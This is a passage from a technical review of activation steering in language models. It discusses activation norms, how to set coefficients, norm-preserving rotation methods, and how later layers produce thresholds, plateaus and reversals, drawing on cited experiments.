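Activation length also differs between models at comparable depths. Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma at layer 22 of 46 and Qwen at layer 32 of 64. They used coefficients ten times as large on Gemma, and attribute the difference to Qwen's shorter activations.

Luo and colleagues give a mean activation length of 11.6 for the middle layer of Llama 8B. The role vectors had length 1, so the coefficient of 2,000 that worked on Gemma would add a vector about 170 times as long as a typical activation there. The coefficients that worked for Eshraghi and colleagues, about 2 on Llama and 30 on Gemma, probably differ partly because activation lengths differ between the two models.

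Gemma's coefficients were ten times as large as Qwen's, but random vectors still affected the two models unequally. At +2,000 on Gemma, they lowered the log-odds of agreeing with the user by 0.15 on average, about a fifth of their effect on Qwen at +200. Gemma's activations may not be exactly ten times as long as Qwen's, which would make the relative strengths unequal. Qwen may also respond more to a disturbance of the same relative size. Measuring the activation lengths at the two steered layers would separate these possibilities.

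### Differences between tokens

Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much the length varies within one layer, three quarters of the way through each of seven models. They used ten collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news and code. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean) for four of the models, averaged over the ten collections.

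| Model | Last token of the prompt | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

At the last prompt token, activation length barely changes between prompts in Llama and Qwen but varies widely in Gemma. Suppose a coefficient gives a relative strength of 1 for an activation of average length, and activations start perpendicular to the steering direction. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an activation one standard deviation longer than average would turn by 43°, and one that much shorter would turn by 47°. In Gemma, the angles would be 33° and 65°. The same coefficient is therefore a moderate push on some Gemma prompts and a very strong one on others, and averaging over prompts hides this difference.

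Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's wide spread to its post-norm design, which also normalizes the output of attention and feed-forward steps before adding it to the stream. They tested only one Gemma model, so other features of Gemma could be responsible. The spread also varied with the text, from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. In all seven models, the spread was smallest after the last block.

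The very large values for prompt tokens in Llama and Qwen come mainly from the first few positions. The first token acts as an attention sink, a position that later tokens attend to heavily regardless of its content, and its activation is far longer than the others. One such token is enough to produce these values. If 99 tokens had activations of length 1 and the first had an activation of length 20, the coefficient of variation would be 159%.

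A coefficient that suits the ordinary tokens therefore barely changes the direction of the first one. In most of the instruction-tuned models, generated tokens vary much less in length, and their mean length hardly changes from one position to the next. Steering only generated tokens therefore gives a more even push than steering the prompt as well. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, with a 90% spread in length during generation.

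### Setting the coefficient relative to the activation

Many of these differences shrink if the operator chooses the coefficient as a multiple of the activation's typical length. Luo and colleagues set

α = r × (mean activation length)

with the mean taken over a validation set at the steered layer. For a steering vector of length 1, the relative coefficient r is the relative strength ρ at a token of average length. They found that the added vector often has to be as long as the activation or longer, and tried values of r from 0.2 to 2.0. At an average token that starts perpendicular to the steering direction, this range corresponds to turns of 11° to 63°.

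The mean length of a set of activations can differ from the length of their mean. Two perpendicular activations of length 10 have a mean length of 10, but their mean is a vector of length 7.1. Luo and colleagues describe the mean length in their text, but the symbol in their formula could be read either way. The mean length also depends on which tokens are included. In the example with one very long first token, including it raises the mean from 1 to 1.19. If that token were 100 times as long as the others, it would nearly double the mean, and someone who averaged over all tokens would steer the ordinary ones about twice as hard as intended.

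A relative coefficient corrects for differences in average activation length between layers and models, and for the length of the steering vector.

Tokens still receive unequal pushes, because the vector is scaled by the same mean length for all of them. A token's relative strength is r × (mean length)/‖h‖, so a token whose activation is half the mean length gets twice the intended push. In a model like Gemma, a mean taken from one kind of text may also fit another kind poorly. Scaling the vector to each token's own length removes this variation, but it adds a very large vector to the first token of a Llama or Qwen prompt. That token is an attention sink, and turning it by the same angle as an ordinary token could disturb attention throughout the text, so an operator may prefer not to steer it.

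Even at the same relative strength, steering turns activations by different angles if they start at different concept scores, so its effect still depends on how far the prompt already leans towards or away from the trait.

Using the same r at different layers makes the pushes equal at injection, but how much of each push remains in later layers also depends on where it was injected. In the growth example, an r of 0.2 leaves a direct contribution of 5.3% at layer 40 when the vector is added at layer 10, and 20% when it is added at layer 40. This may partly explain why the sweep in *Look Before You Steer* used coefficients that were too large at a late layer after scaling them to the activation length there. To see how much of each push remains at the end, an operator could run the model with and without steering and measure the angle between the two final activations.

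## Experiments that change direction and norm separately

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the norm of an activation, so a sweep over the steering strength α cannot show which of the two affects the model's behaviour. Methods that rotate activations are based on the assumptions that concepts lie in the direction and that the norm should stay fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both assumptions by varying one quantity while holding the other fixed. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity.

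### Probes on direction and on length

A probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts from an activation whether a text shows some concept. For each model and dataset, Aparin and Gaintseva trained one probe on the raw activation h, one on h/‖h‖, which keeps only the direction, and one on the norm ‖h‖.

Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, probes on the raw activations were right on 58% to 93% of examples. Removing the length of the activations changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every combination. Probes that received only the length were right on 45% to 58% of examples, close to guessing. This was true even for Gemma 2 9B, whose activations vary in length far more than those of the other models.

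The length of an activation is therefore almost no help in telling whether a text is truthful, positive or toxic. But the probes only separated texts with a trait from texts without it. They did not measure how strongly a text showed the trait, so they don't test Olah's idea that points further out along the same ray represent the same feature at greater intensity.

A probe measures what can be read from an activation, which may differ from what steering changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the two over a family of candidate directions. In every case where the comparison was possible, the directions that worked best for steering by rotation differed from those that worked best for probing. Direct tests of steering are therefore better evidence about the role of the norm than probing results.

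### Six steering rules

For those tests, Aparin and Gaintseva built one difference-of-means direction s per model and dataset split, from 256 pairs of texts, and applied it with six rules. All six move an activation h within the plane containing h and s. In the table, γ is a target concept score, and e is the unit vector along the component of h perpendicular to s.

| Rule | Steered activation | Concept score afterwards | Length afterwards |
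|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | h + αs | differs between tokens | changed |
| Renormalized addition | h + αs, rescaled to length ‖h‖ | differs between tokens | unchanged |
| Matched addition | h + αs, with a separate α for each token | γ for every token | changed |
| Matched rotation | ‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) e) | γ for every token | unchanged |
| Fixed-angle rotation | h turned towards s by the same angle for every token | differs between tokens | unchanged |
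| Scaled rotation | β‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) e) | γ for every token | β times as long |

Matched addition and matched rotation give each token the same direction, so any difference in their results must come from the token's length. The same is true of plain and renormalized addition at equal α. If a token starts perpendicular to s, matched addition makes it 1.05 times as long at γ = 0.3, 1.15 times at 0.5 and 1.40 times at 0.7.

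Aparin and Gaintseva steered the residual stream at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, with target scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For rules that use one setting for all tokens, they searched for the setting that brought the average score to the target. Depending on the task, they measured the effect with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the share of positive continuations, or the share of non-toxic continuations. To measure damage, they divided the steered model's perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages by the unsteered model's, and asked the steered model 300 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

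### What a longer activation changes

Scaled rotation is the cleanest test because it changes only the length. Aparin and Gaintseva tried β from 0.9 to 1.2. The table compares the unchanged length with the longest one tested. The angle is how far a token turns if it starts perpendicular to s.

| Target score γ | Angle | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task gain in points, β = 1 | Task gain in points, β = 1.2 |
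|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, making the activation 1.2 times as long cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 cases. Seven models, four datasets and two splits would give 56 cases, and the paper does not explain the difference. Shortening the activation to 0.9 times its length raised the perplexity ratio to 262.5.

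The longer activation lowers perplexity, but a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still badly broken. In cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, the longer activation removes only about 12% of the added loss at both γ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5.

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that length hardly affects the concept itself, because the task scores at γ = 0.7 stayed within 2.5 points of one another across the four lengths. But the gains there were small, and they more than doubled, from 2.3 points at β = 0.9 to 4.8 at β = 1.2. At γ = 0.1 the gain fell from 2.0 points at β = 0.9 to 0.8 at β = 1.2. The conclusion holds better at γ = 0.3 and 0.5, where the gain varied by no more than a tenth across the lengths.

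The task gains are also not proportional to the angle of rotation. Successive target scores correspond to rotations about 12° to 14° apart, but the gains at unchanged length were 1.6, 6.0, 6.7 and 3.5 points. Under plain addition, rotation slows as strength increases, but this cannot explain the curve here because the rule sets each token's final score directly. The cause must be the response of later layers, the conversion from logits to text, or the breakdown of the text at high scores.

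### The same difference in length, with different results

Matched addition and matched rotation performed about equally at low scores. Matched rotation produced the best task score of any rule at γ = 0.5, but at high scores it had much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy than matched addition. This agrees with the scaled-rotation results, since matched addition lets the activation grow.

Plain and renormalized addition, by contrast, had similar task scores and perplexity at every strength. For a token that starts perpendicular to s and reaches a score of 0.7, addition makes the activation 1.4 times as long before rescaling in both comparisons. It is therefore puzzling that removing this extra length does serious damage in only one of them.

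Calibration may explain part of this. Aparin and Gaintseva chose α so that the average score on one set of activations matched the target, then measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages. If activations in those passages are longer, or start at lower scores, the same α turns them less than intended. The matched rules bring every token to 0.7 whatever the text. So the perplexity tests may have compared moderate steering under the addition rules with extreme steering under the matched rules, and activation length matters little when steering is moderate.

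Fixed-angle rotation had much higher perplexity at high scores than renormalized addition, although both preserve the activation's length and have the same average score. Preserving length is therefore not enough to keep a model stable. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference to how each method spreads the rotation across tokens.

The first token's activation has a very large norm in Llama and Qwen, which may matter here. Adding a steering vector barely turns this activation, while rotating by a fixed angle turns it as far as every other token's, which could disturb predictions throughout a passage. Repeating the comparison without steering the first token could test this.

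### Capacity or weaker later layers

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length sets the token's "representational capacity". On this view, if the length is fixed, strongly steering a concept leaves too little room for information about the context. When an activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector, matched rotation at γ = 0.7 shrinks its original component to 71% of its former size. With β = 1.2, the component is 86% of its former size, and matched addition leaves it unchanged.

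At γ = 0.7, the concept accounts for 49% of the activation's squared length, however long the activation is. Each block normalizes its input, so the next block reads the same vector whatever β is. Length can therefore matter only through the skip connection, because later updates turn a longer activation less. Every later step up to the unembedding also reads a normalized copy, so lengthening an activation by 20% is almost exactly equivalent to shrinking every later update at that token by a sixth.

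This makes the simpler explanation close to a mathematical fact for these models. Perplexity improves at γ = 0.7, which means the last quarter of the network responds badly to a strongly rotated activation and the model predicts better when this response has less weight. The capacity account could still describe what goes wrong if the harmful updates are the ones that overwrite the context.

The results at weak steering slightly favour the simpler explanation, that a longer activation weakens the later layers. Weakening them should hurt a model that is working almost normally, whereas added capacity alone should not. At γ = 0.1, perplexity was higher with β = 1.2 than with β = 1, and it was lowest with β = 0.9 or 1 in 51 of 70 cases. These differences are very small, though.

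Steering at other depths would be a stronger test. After the last block, no updates remain to shrink, so matched addition and matched rotation should give identical output. When steering is applied earlier, more updates remain, so the length should usually matter more. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one depth and list this as a limitation.

Another of their experiments shows that the concept score doesn't capture everything about direction that affects text quality. They held the length and the score fixed and rotated the rest of the activation. A rotation of 0.1 radians (5.7°) raised perplexity by 5% to 6%, and one of 0.2 radians raised it by 22% to 23%. Among larger rotations, those along the directions in which activations vary most did more damage than those in random directions.

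### Methods that keep the length fixed

Researchers who propose rotation methods report better results for strict norm preservation. Vu and Nguyen's method, Angular Steering, rotates the normalized copy of the activation that each attention and feed-forward step reads. It does this at every block and doesn't edit the residual stream directly. They steered six models towards target angles at 10° intervals around a full circle and tested them on tinyBenchmarks, a set of 100-question tests.

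Accuracy stayed close to the unsteered level at most angles and sometimes exceeded it. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so small gains are probably noise. The exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, where accuracy fell on all the benchmarks between 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen attribute the drop to other features that overlap with the rotation plane, a problem they expect to be worse in small models.

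These benchmark runs are weak evidence for norm preservation, because they used an adaptive version of the method, which rotates an activation only if it points towards the refusal direction. Activations from harmless prompts mostly point away from that direction, and benchmark questions are harmless, so the method probably left many of their activations unchanged. Without this condition, the two models with 3 billion parameters often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles.

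Using an angle instead of a coefficient doesn't make the response proportional either. When Vu and Nguyen steered between sadness and happiness, the happiness score rose gradually from 0° to 140°, stayed high until 180°, and later fell between 290° and 310°. By contrast, the activation's component along a single direction follows a cosine as the angle changes, so it rises and falls at equal rates.

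Spherical Steering, which You, Deng and Chen introduced in 2026, rotates activations towards a difference-of-means direction without changing their length. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), it compares each activation's affinity to that direction and to the opposite direction, and rotates the activation only if the comparison favours the opposite direction strongly enough.

This gate adds a threshold to the method. Its score is the probability that the activation aligns with the opposite direction minus the probability that it aligns with the target. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* computes the score with a sharpness setting of 20. If the probabilities come from a softmax over 20 times each cosine, the score is 0.76 when the activation's cosine with the target is −0.05 and −0.76 when it is +0.05, so a tiny difference in the activation's starting direction can switch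 the rotation on or off. The rule that Aparin and Gaintseva call Spherical Steering (matched rotation in the table) has no gate, so the original method may not have the same high perplexity.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) uses rotation to make models resist harmful prompts. Rotation defended better than a matched additive update that did not preserve the activation's length, and both largely preserved the activations of benign prompts. This supports rotation, but the two updates may not have been evenly matched. If the added vector is as long as the arc that the rotation travels, addition turns the activation less, by only 38° when the rotation is 45°.

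### Does Angular Steering keep the length?

*Selective Steering* argues that Angular Steering fails on small models because its efficient implementation does not preserve length, and offers a proof. The proof is mistaken. Let p be the part of h that lies in the rotation plane, and let w be the unit vector in that plane at the target angle. The efficient formula is

h_steered = (h − p) + ‖p‖w

The vector h − p is perpendicular to the plane and ‖p‖w lies in it, so by Pythagoras the squared length of their sum is ‖h − p‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖² at every angle.

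The proof considers a target angle of zero, shows that the steered activation usually differs from h, and infers that its length must differ too. This doesn't follow, because different vectors can have the same length. For example, if the part of h in the plane is (3, 4), Angular Steering's formula turns it into (5, 0), which also has length 5. The formula moves every activation to the same angle in the plane, so it removes the differences in angle between activations. Selective Steering preserves these differences because it turns every activation by the same angle.

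Selective Steering also rotates activations only at layers where the average activations for the two kinds of training prompt lie on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. The paper tests each method on five tinyBenchmarks tasks, at the setting that changed refusal most. These are the average accuracies over the seven models with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Average accuracy |
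|---|---|
| No steering | 60.7% |
| Selective Steering | 60.6% |
| Angular Steering, adaptive version | 52.9% |
| Plain addition | 24.7% |
| Angular Steering | 23.1% |

Selective Steering also changed refusal as much as or more than the other methods in most of the models, so its high accuracy doesn't simply reflect weak steering. Norm preservation cannot explain the advantage either, because Angular Steering preserves the norm in theory and does as badly as plain addition here. The choice of layers and the use of a fixed rotation instead of a target angle are more likely causes. The paper reports that removing either layer selection or its rotation formula causes a large drop in performance. If the second test replaced the fixed rotation with a target angle, it compared two rotations that both preserve the norm.

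### Where the findings conflict

The experiments seem to conflict on whether an operator should keep the length fixed, probably in large part because they intervene in different places. Aparin and Gaintseva changed the residual stream, where the next normalization discards the length. Vu and Nguyen rotated the normalized copy. Nothing rescales that copy before attention or the feed-forward network uses it, so a longer vector would give them an input of a size they rarely receive in training. Keeping the length fixed is a sensible precaution there, even if a longer activation helps in the residual stream.

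The methods also differ in how far they turn an activation. Rotation in a fixed plane leaves most of the activation unchanged, so even a large angle may produce a small concept score. Aparin and Gaintseva found that length made little difference at concept scores of 0.1 and 0.3, which is compatible with the good results for norm-preserving methods.

The perplexity figures also measure different things. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia, while Vu and Nguyen used the unsteered model to score text written by the steered one. A model steered to write fluent but always cheerful prose could do well on Vu and Nguyen's measure and badly on Aparin and Gaintseva's. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, because it is easy to predict.

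Papers also report conflicting results for the same method. Vu and Nguyen report that their models with 7 billion parameters or more produce coherent text at every angle, even without the adaptive filter. *Selective Steering* reports that Gemma 2 9B, also without the filter, has zero accuracy on all five tasks. Both papers apply the rotation at every layer, so layer choice cannot explain the conflict, and a difference in implementation is more likely.

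Calibration on one kind of text can also favour some directions over others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* matched the strength of gated rotations on neutral sentences and then steered on task texts. Some directions received a larger intervention on the task than the difference of means did, although the nominal strength was equal. According to the paper, its comparisons of steering performance under rotation therefore mix the effect of the geometry with the effect of the gate. It did not include an ungated rotation, which would have separated them.

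## How later layers produce thresholds and reversals

Normalization explains why the effect of steering levels off, but it makes the effect start slowly only when the activation points well away from the steering direction. Yet many measured curves start flat, and some turn back down. The attention and feed-forward steps after the steered layer can cause both the flat start and the reversal, because they barely respond to some changes in their input and respond strongly to others.

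### One neuron with a threshold

A feed-forward network contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the normalized activation, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds the result to the residual stream along a direction of its own. Suppose one neuron reads the cosine c between the activation and the steering direction s, and fires only above 0.3:

output = max(0, c − 0.3)

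If the activation starts perpendicular to s, its cosine with s after steering is ρ/√(1 + ρ²), by the angle formula. The neuron outputs zero until ρ reaches about 0.31. Its output then rises quickly and flattens out, never exceeding 0.7 because a cosine cannot exceed 1.

The last column of the table adds a second neuron. It reads the same cosine, fires only above 0.8, and writes four times the excess in the opposite direction.

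| ρ | Cosine with s | First neuron | Both neurons together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| very large | 1 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

One gate and one normalization produce a threshold followed by saturation. Adding a second gate makes the effect rise and then fall to slightly below zero as the steering strength increases, even though the activation keeps turning towards s.

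The threshold also depends on the prompt. The first neuron switches on at ρ = 0.11 when the activation starts at c = 0.2, but only at ρ = 0.51 when it starts at c = −0.2.

Real neurons switch on more gradually. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each neuron computes a gate and a value from the activation and multiplies them. Only the gate passes through a smooth threshold. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives the response to a small push as the change in the gate times the old value, plus the change in the value times the old gate. This formula leaves out the product of the two changes, which can dominate at high strength. Ignoring normalization, suppose the gate is 1 + x and the value is 2 − x at strength x. The output is 2 at x = 0, 2.25 at 0.5, 2 again at 1, 0 at 2 and −4 at 3, so a single neuron's output can rise, fall and change sign as strength increases.

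### Attention that switches its source

In attention, each token scores itself and every earlier token. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the token collects information from each in proportion to its weight. Suppose a token's score for an instruction starts 4 below its score for the user's question and rises by 2 per unit of α. If only these two matter, the instruction's share of the attention follows the same S-curve as a choice between two answers, rising from 2% at α = 0 to 98% at α = 4. The token then collects almost all its information from the instruction instead of the question.

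The attention scores need not change linearly with the steering strength α either. Each score is the product of a query from the reading token and a key from the token it attends to, as a commenter notes in the discussion under Shinkle and Heimersheim's *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (2025). When a steered token attends to itself or to another steered token, steering changes both the query and the key, so the score contains a term in α².

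### Slope and curvature at small strengths

For small α, a standard expansion separates the proportional part of the response from the rest. Let y be the log-odds of the behaviour. Then

y(α) ≈ y(0) + α (g·v) + ½ α² (v·Hv)

Here g is the gradient, the vector of rates at which y changes with each entry of the activation, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For an output with many components, such as the logits, the gradients form a matrix called the Jacobian. The first-order term is proportional to α, and the second-order term makes the effect nonlinear in α.

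If the slope g·v is 2 and the curvature v·Hv is −0.5, the predicted change is 2α − 0.25α². The straight-line estimate, 2α, is 14% too high at α = 1 and 33% too high at α = 2. The predicted change peaks at α = 4 and returns to zero at α = 8.

The expansion approximates the curve near ρ = 0 and can fail completely at larger strengths. The first neuron in the table has zero slope and zero curvature at ρ = 0, so the expansion predicts no response at any strength. A slope measured on the unsteered model can therefore leave out the effect of every neuron that steering has not yet switched on.

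In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested how well linear approximations describe single transformer blocks. They found that a block's Jacobians at different activations that the model can reach are strongly correlated. Their steering method treats each block as linear, using its Jacobian at the average activation of prompts that show the desired trait. At every layer, it measures how far the activation's component along the steering direction is from a target and adds a correction. They report that it outperforms other methods on toxicity, truthfulness and refusal.

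This is good evidence that a linear approximation is useful over one block, but weaker evidence about a single large push that travels through twenty blocks. The method corrects its errors at each layer, which plain steering does not. The Jacobians are also similar partly because the skip connection contributes the same identity matrix to all of them.

*FishBack* (2026) describes a method that steers in 30 steps but computes the Jacobian only once, at the starting activation. Recomputing it at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, because the error in each new estimate outweighed the benefit of an up-to-date Jacobian. The Jacobian therefore changed little compared with the estimation error, though it may still have changed a lot in absolute terms.

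### Sharp and flat directions

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) applied the second-order part of this account to steering vectors. For each behaviour, the paper chose a target token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined a loss L as the negative log-probability of that token at the first generated position, averaged over prompts. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the entries of the steering vector. Its eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues are the sharp directions, along which a small change in the vector can change the loss a lot, and those with the smallest are the flat directions.

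They prove that the steering Hessian is the sum of two parts:

H_steer = α² × average over prompts of [ JᵀCJ + Σ_j (∂ℓ/∂z_j) ∇²z_j ]

J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits z, ℓ is the loss on one prompt, and C is the curvature that softmax contributes. The first part would remain even if every later layer were linear. Only the second part, which contains the second derivatives of the logits, measures how nonlinear the later layers are. Azizi and colleagues write that the first part typically dominates. A direction is therefore sharp mainly because the logits respond strongly to it, and sharpness alone is not evidence that the later layers are nonlinear.

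The experiments used difference-of-means vectors for four behaviours (sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal) at three layers each in Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which gives 36 conditions. The 15 sharpest directions held only 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length. Subtracting that part shortened the vector by less than 3% and left its cosine with the original above 0.974. The reported curvature along the vector fell by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4.

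This factor is the largest curvature in any direction divided by the largest that remains after the subtraction. A vector with at most 5% of its squared length in the sharp directions cannot have had close to the largest curvature before the subtraction, so its own curvature may have fallen by more or less than the reported factor.

Azizi and colleagues also steered with the sharp part alone. In every condition, this favoured the opposite behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs. On Llama, the rate was 99% or 100% at every layer for both sycophancy and refusal. However, random directions also gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 rates for the sharp part were higher than that. The paper counts an input as reversed when the opposite token has a higher probability than the target token, so a prompt on which the unsteered model already preferred the opposite token could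 count as reversed even if steering did nothing. The evidence for reversal is strong on Llama and for refusal on Qwen, and much weaker on Mistral, where the rates ran from 60% to 89%.

These reversals also differ from a curve that rises and then falls. The rates are averages over ten strengths from 0.25 to 5, so they do not show whether the effect changes direction as α increases. It could do so if the main part of a vector had a steady positive effect and the sharp part had a negative effect that grew with α².

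In generated text, the vectors without their sharp part outperformed the originals in all 25 conditions. On Mistral at layer 13, for example, the positive-sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. On Llama at α = 3, removing the sharp part also made the steered next-token distribution three to four times closer to the unsteered one. Part of the improvement could therefore come from gentler steering, which a smaller α might also have achieved.

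Azizi and colleagues argue that the reversals occur because the Jacobian to the logits varies erratically between inputs. Skifstad and colleagues found similar Jacobians across inputs, but each of theirs describes only one block, and small differences can compound over many blocks. If every block amplified the same small change 10% more on one input than on another, the change would be 4.6 times as large on the first input after 16 blocks.

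### Plateaus and the boundaries between them

Work on thresholds in the later layers began with experiments that used random directions rather than steering for a behaviour. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated an early-layer activation of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. When they started from a real activation, the probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached 40°, but when they started from a random vector with similar statistics, the probabilities changed immediately. A vector perpendicular to the activation needs a ρ of 0.84 to turn it by 40°, so a plateau this wide would hide the effect of most weak steering.

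They had predicted this from the theory that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Under that theory, the features interfere slightly with one another, so the network needs to suppress the resulting noise. Heimersheim also warned that the result might have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on unusual inputs.

The evidence is weaker for a second claim, that the network is especially sensitive to its own features. It was based on the finding that rotating an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating it in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) proposed a better baseline for such comparisons, and Heimersheim later wrote that baseline effects may largely explain the difference.

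In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped somewhere in the middle and then stayed nearly constant again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to the distance moved.

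In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in the OLMo and Qwen 2 families, the jump was sharper in larger models and in models trained for longer, and untrained models gave nearly straight curves. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. A path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, but hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along it. Because the jump involves many neurons, a single neuron is a poor model of it.

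Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that causes the plateaus. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary between them sharper with each layer between the interpolation and the measurement. Freezing the attention outputs at their average along the path hardly changed the curves, but freezing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus. The plateaus remained in a version of the model without LayerNorm, and the Jacobians of the feed-forward networks were largest at the boundaries.

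This is the clearest evidence that feed-forward layers cause thresholds, but it understates what attention might do under steering. Shinkle and Heimersheim changed only the last token, so the rest of the context stayed the same. Steering every token also changes the information attention reads from the context. The LayerNorm result comes from a model originally trained with LayerNorm, and a model trained without it from the start might behave differently.

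Layers that are each nearly linear can together produce a sharp threshold because their effects build up. Suppose an activation lies a fraction x of the way from A to B, and each layer moves it to 3x² − 2x³. This function is a gentle S-shaped curve that moves any point by less than 0.1.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
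| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After five layers, moving the start from 0.4 to 0.6 takes the result almost all the way from A to B. This also suggests that steering at an early layer should produce a sharper threshold than steering at a late one. Janiak and colleagues saw a similar difference in Qwen2-1.5B, where the jump was smoother when they interpolated after layer 7 than after layer 1.

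### Later tests of the plateaus

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, revisited sensitive directions in six models, including Gemma 2 9B. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 towards difference-of-means directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, and recorded the angle at which the resulting change near the end of the network crossed a threshold. They repeated this with mixtures of two directions.

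If the network responded only to the size of a perturbation, a mixture of directions would cross the threshold at the same size as a pure direction. Their model of the response has an exponent p, which is 2 in this case and larger when pure directions are more effective than mixtures. They measured about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that the sine of the angle needed to cross the threshold is only about 5% larger for an even mixture than for a pure direction.

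Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested whether steering works by moving activations across such boundaries. They call the regions basins because later layers draw activations inside a region closer together. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in separate basins. When the researchers rotated an activation from English towards Chinese, the model's most likely next token changed from English to Chinese as the activation entered the Chinese basin.

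If the effect depends on crossing a boundary, an operator should choose the strength for each token so that the push ends inside the target basin, neither short of it nor past it. Finlayson and colleagues tried this by steering 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia and 10,000 of other web text towards Chinese. The table gives the share of tokens after which the model's top choice was Chinese.

| How they set the strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
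|---|---|---|
| Full difference between the language averages | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One strength, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| A strength for each token that reaches the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| The best strength for each token, found by trial | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Aiming for the basin beat a single tuned strength by 1 point on Wikipedia and 3 points on other text, but tuning the single strength accounted for much more of the improvement. The position of the basin does not fully determine the best strength for a token, as the gap between the last two rows shows.

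Crossing a threshold once can change a whole answer. In one example, Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response into a basin associated with refusal. The model refused, and the activations of the later, unsteered tokens also tended to fall in that basin.

The plateaus seem to be specific to real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found no plateaus around artificial activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder features. A steered activation is also artificial, so the network may dampen a further push less than it dampened the first.

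### When the effective direction changes

Even without a threshold, the effect can reverse if the direction that increases a concept depends on where the activation is. Let f(h) measure how strongly an activation h shows the concept. The gain from a small step along v is proportional to the cosine between v and the gradient of f at that point. Suppose the gradient starts out aligned with v and turns away by 30° for each unit of steering strength α. The score then rises more and more slowly until α = 3, where the gradient is perpendicular to v, and falls back to its starting value by α = 6.

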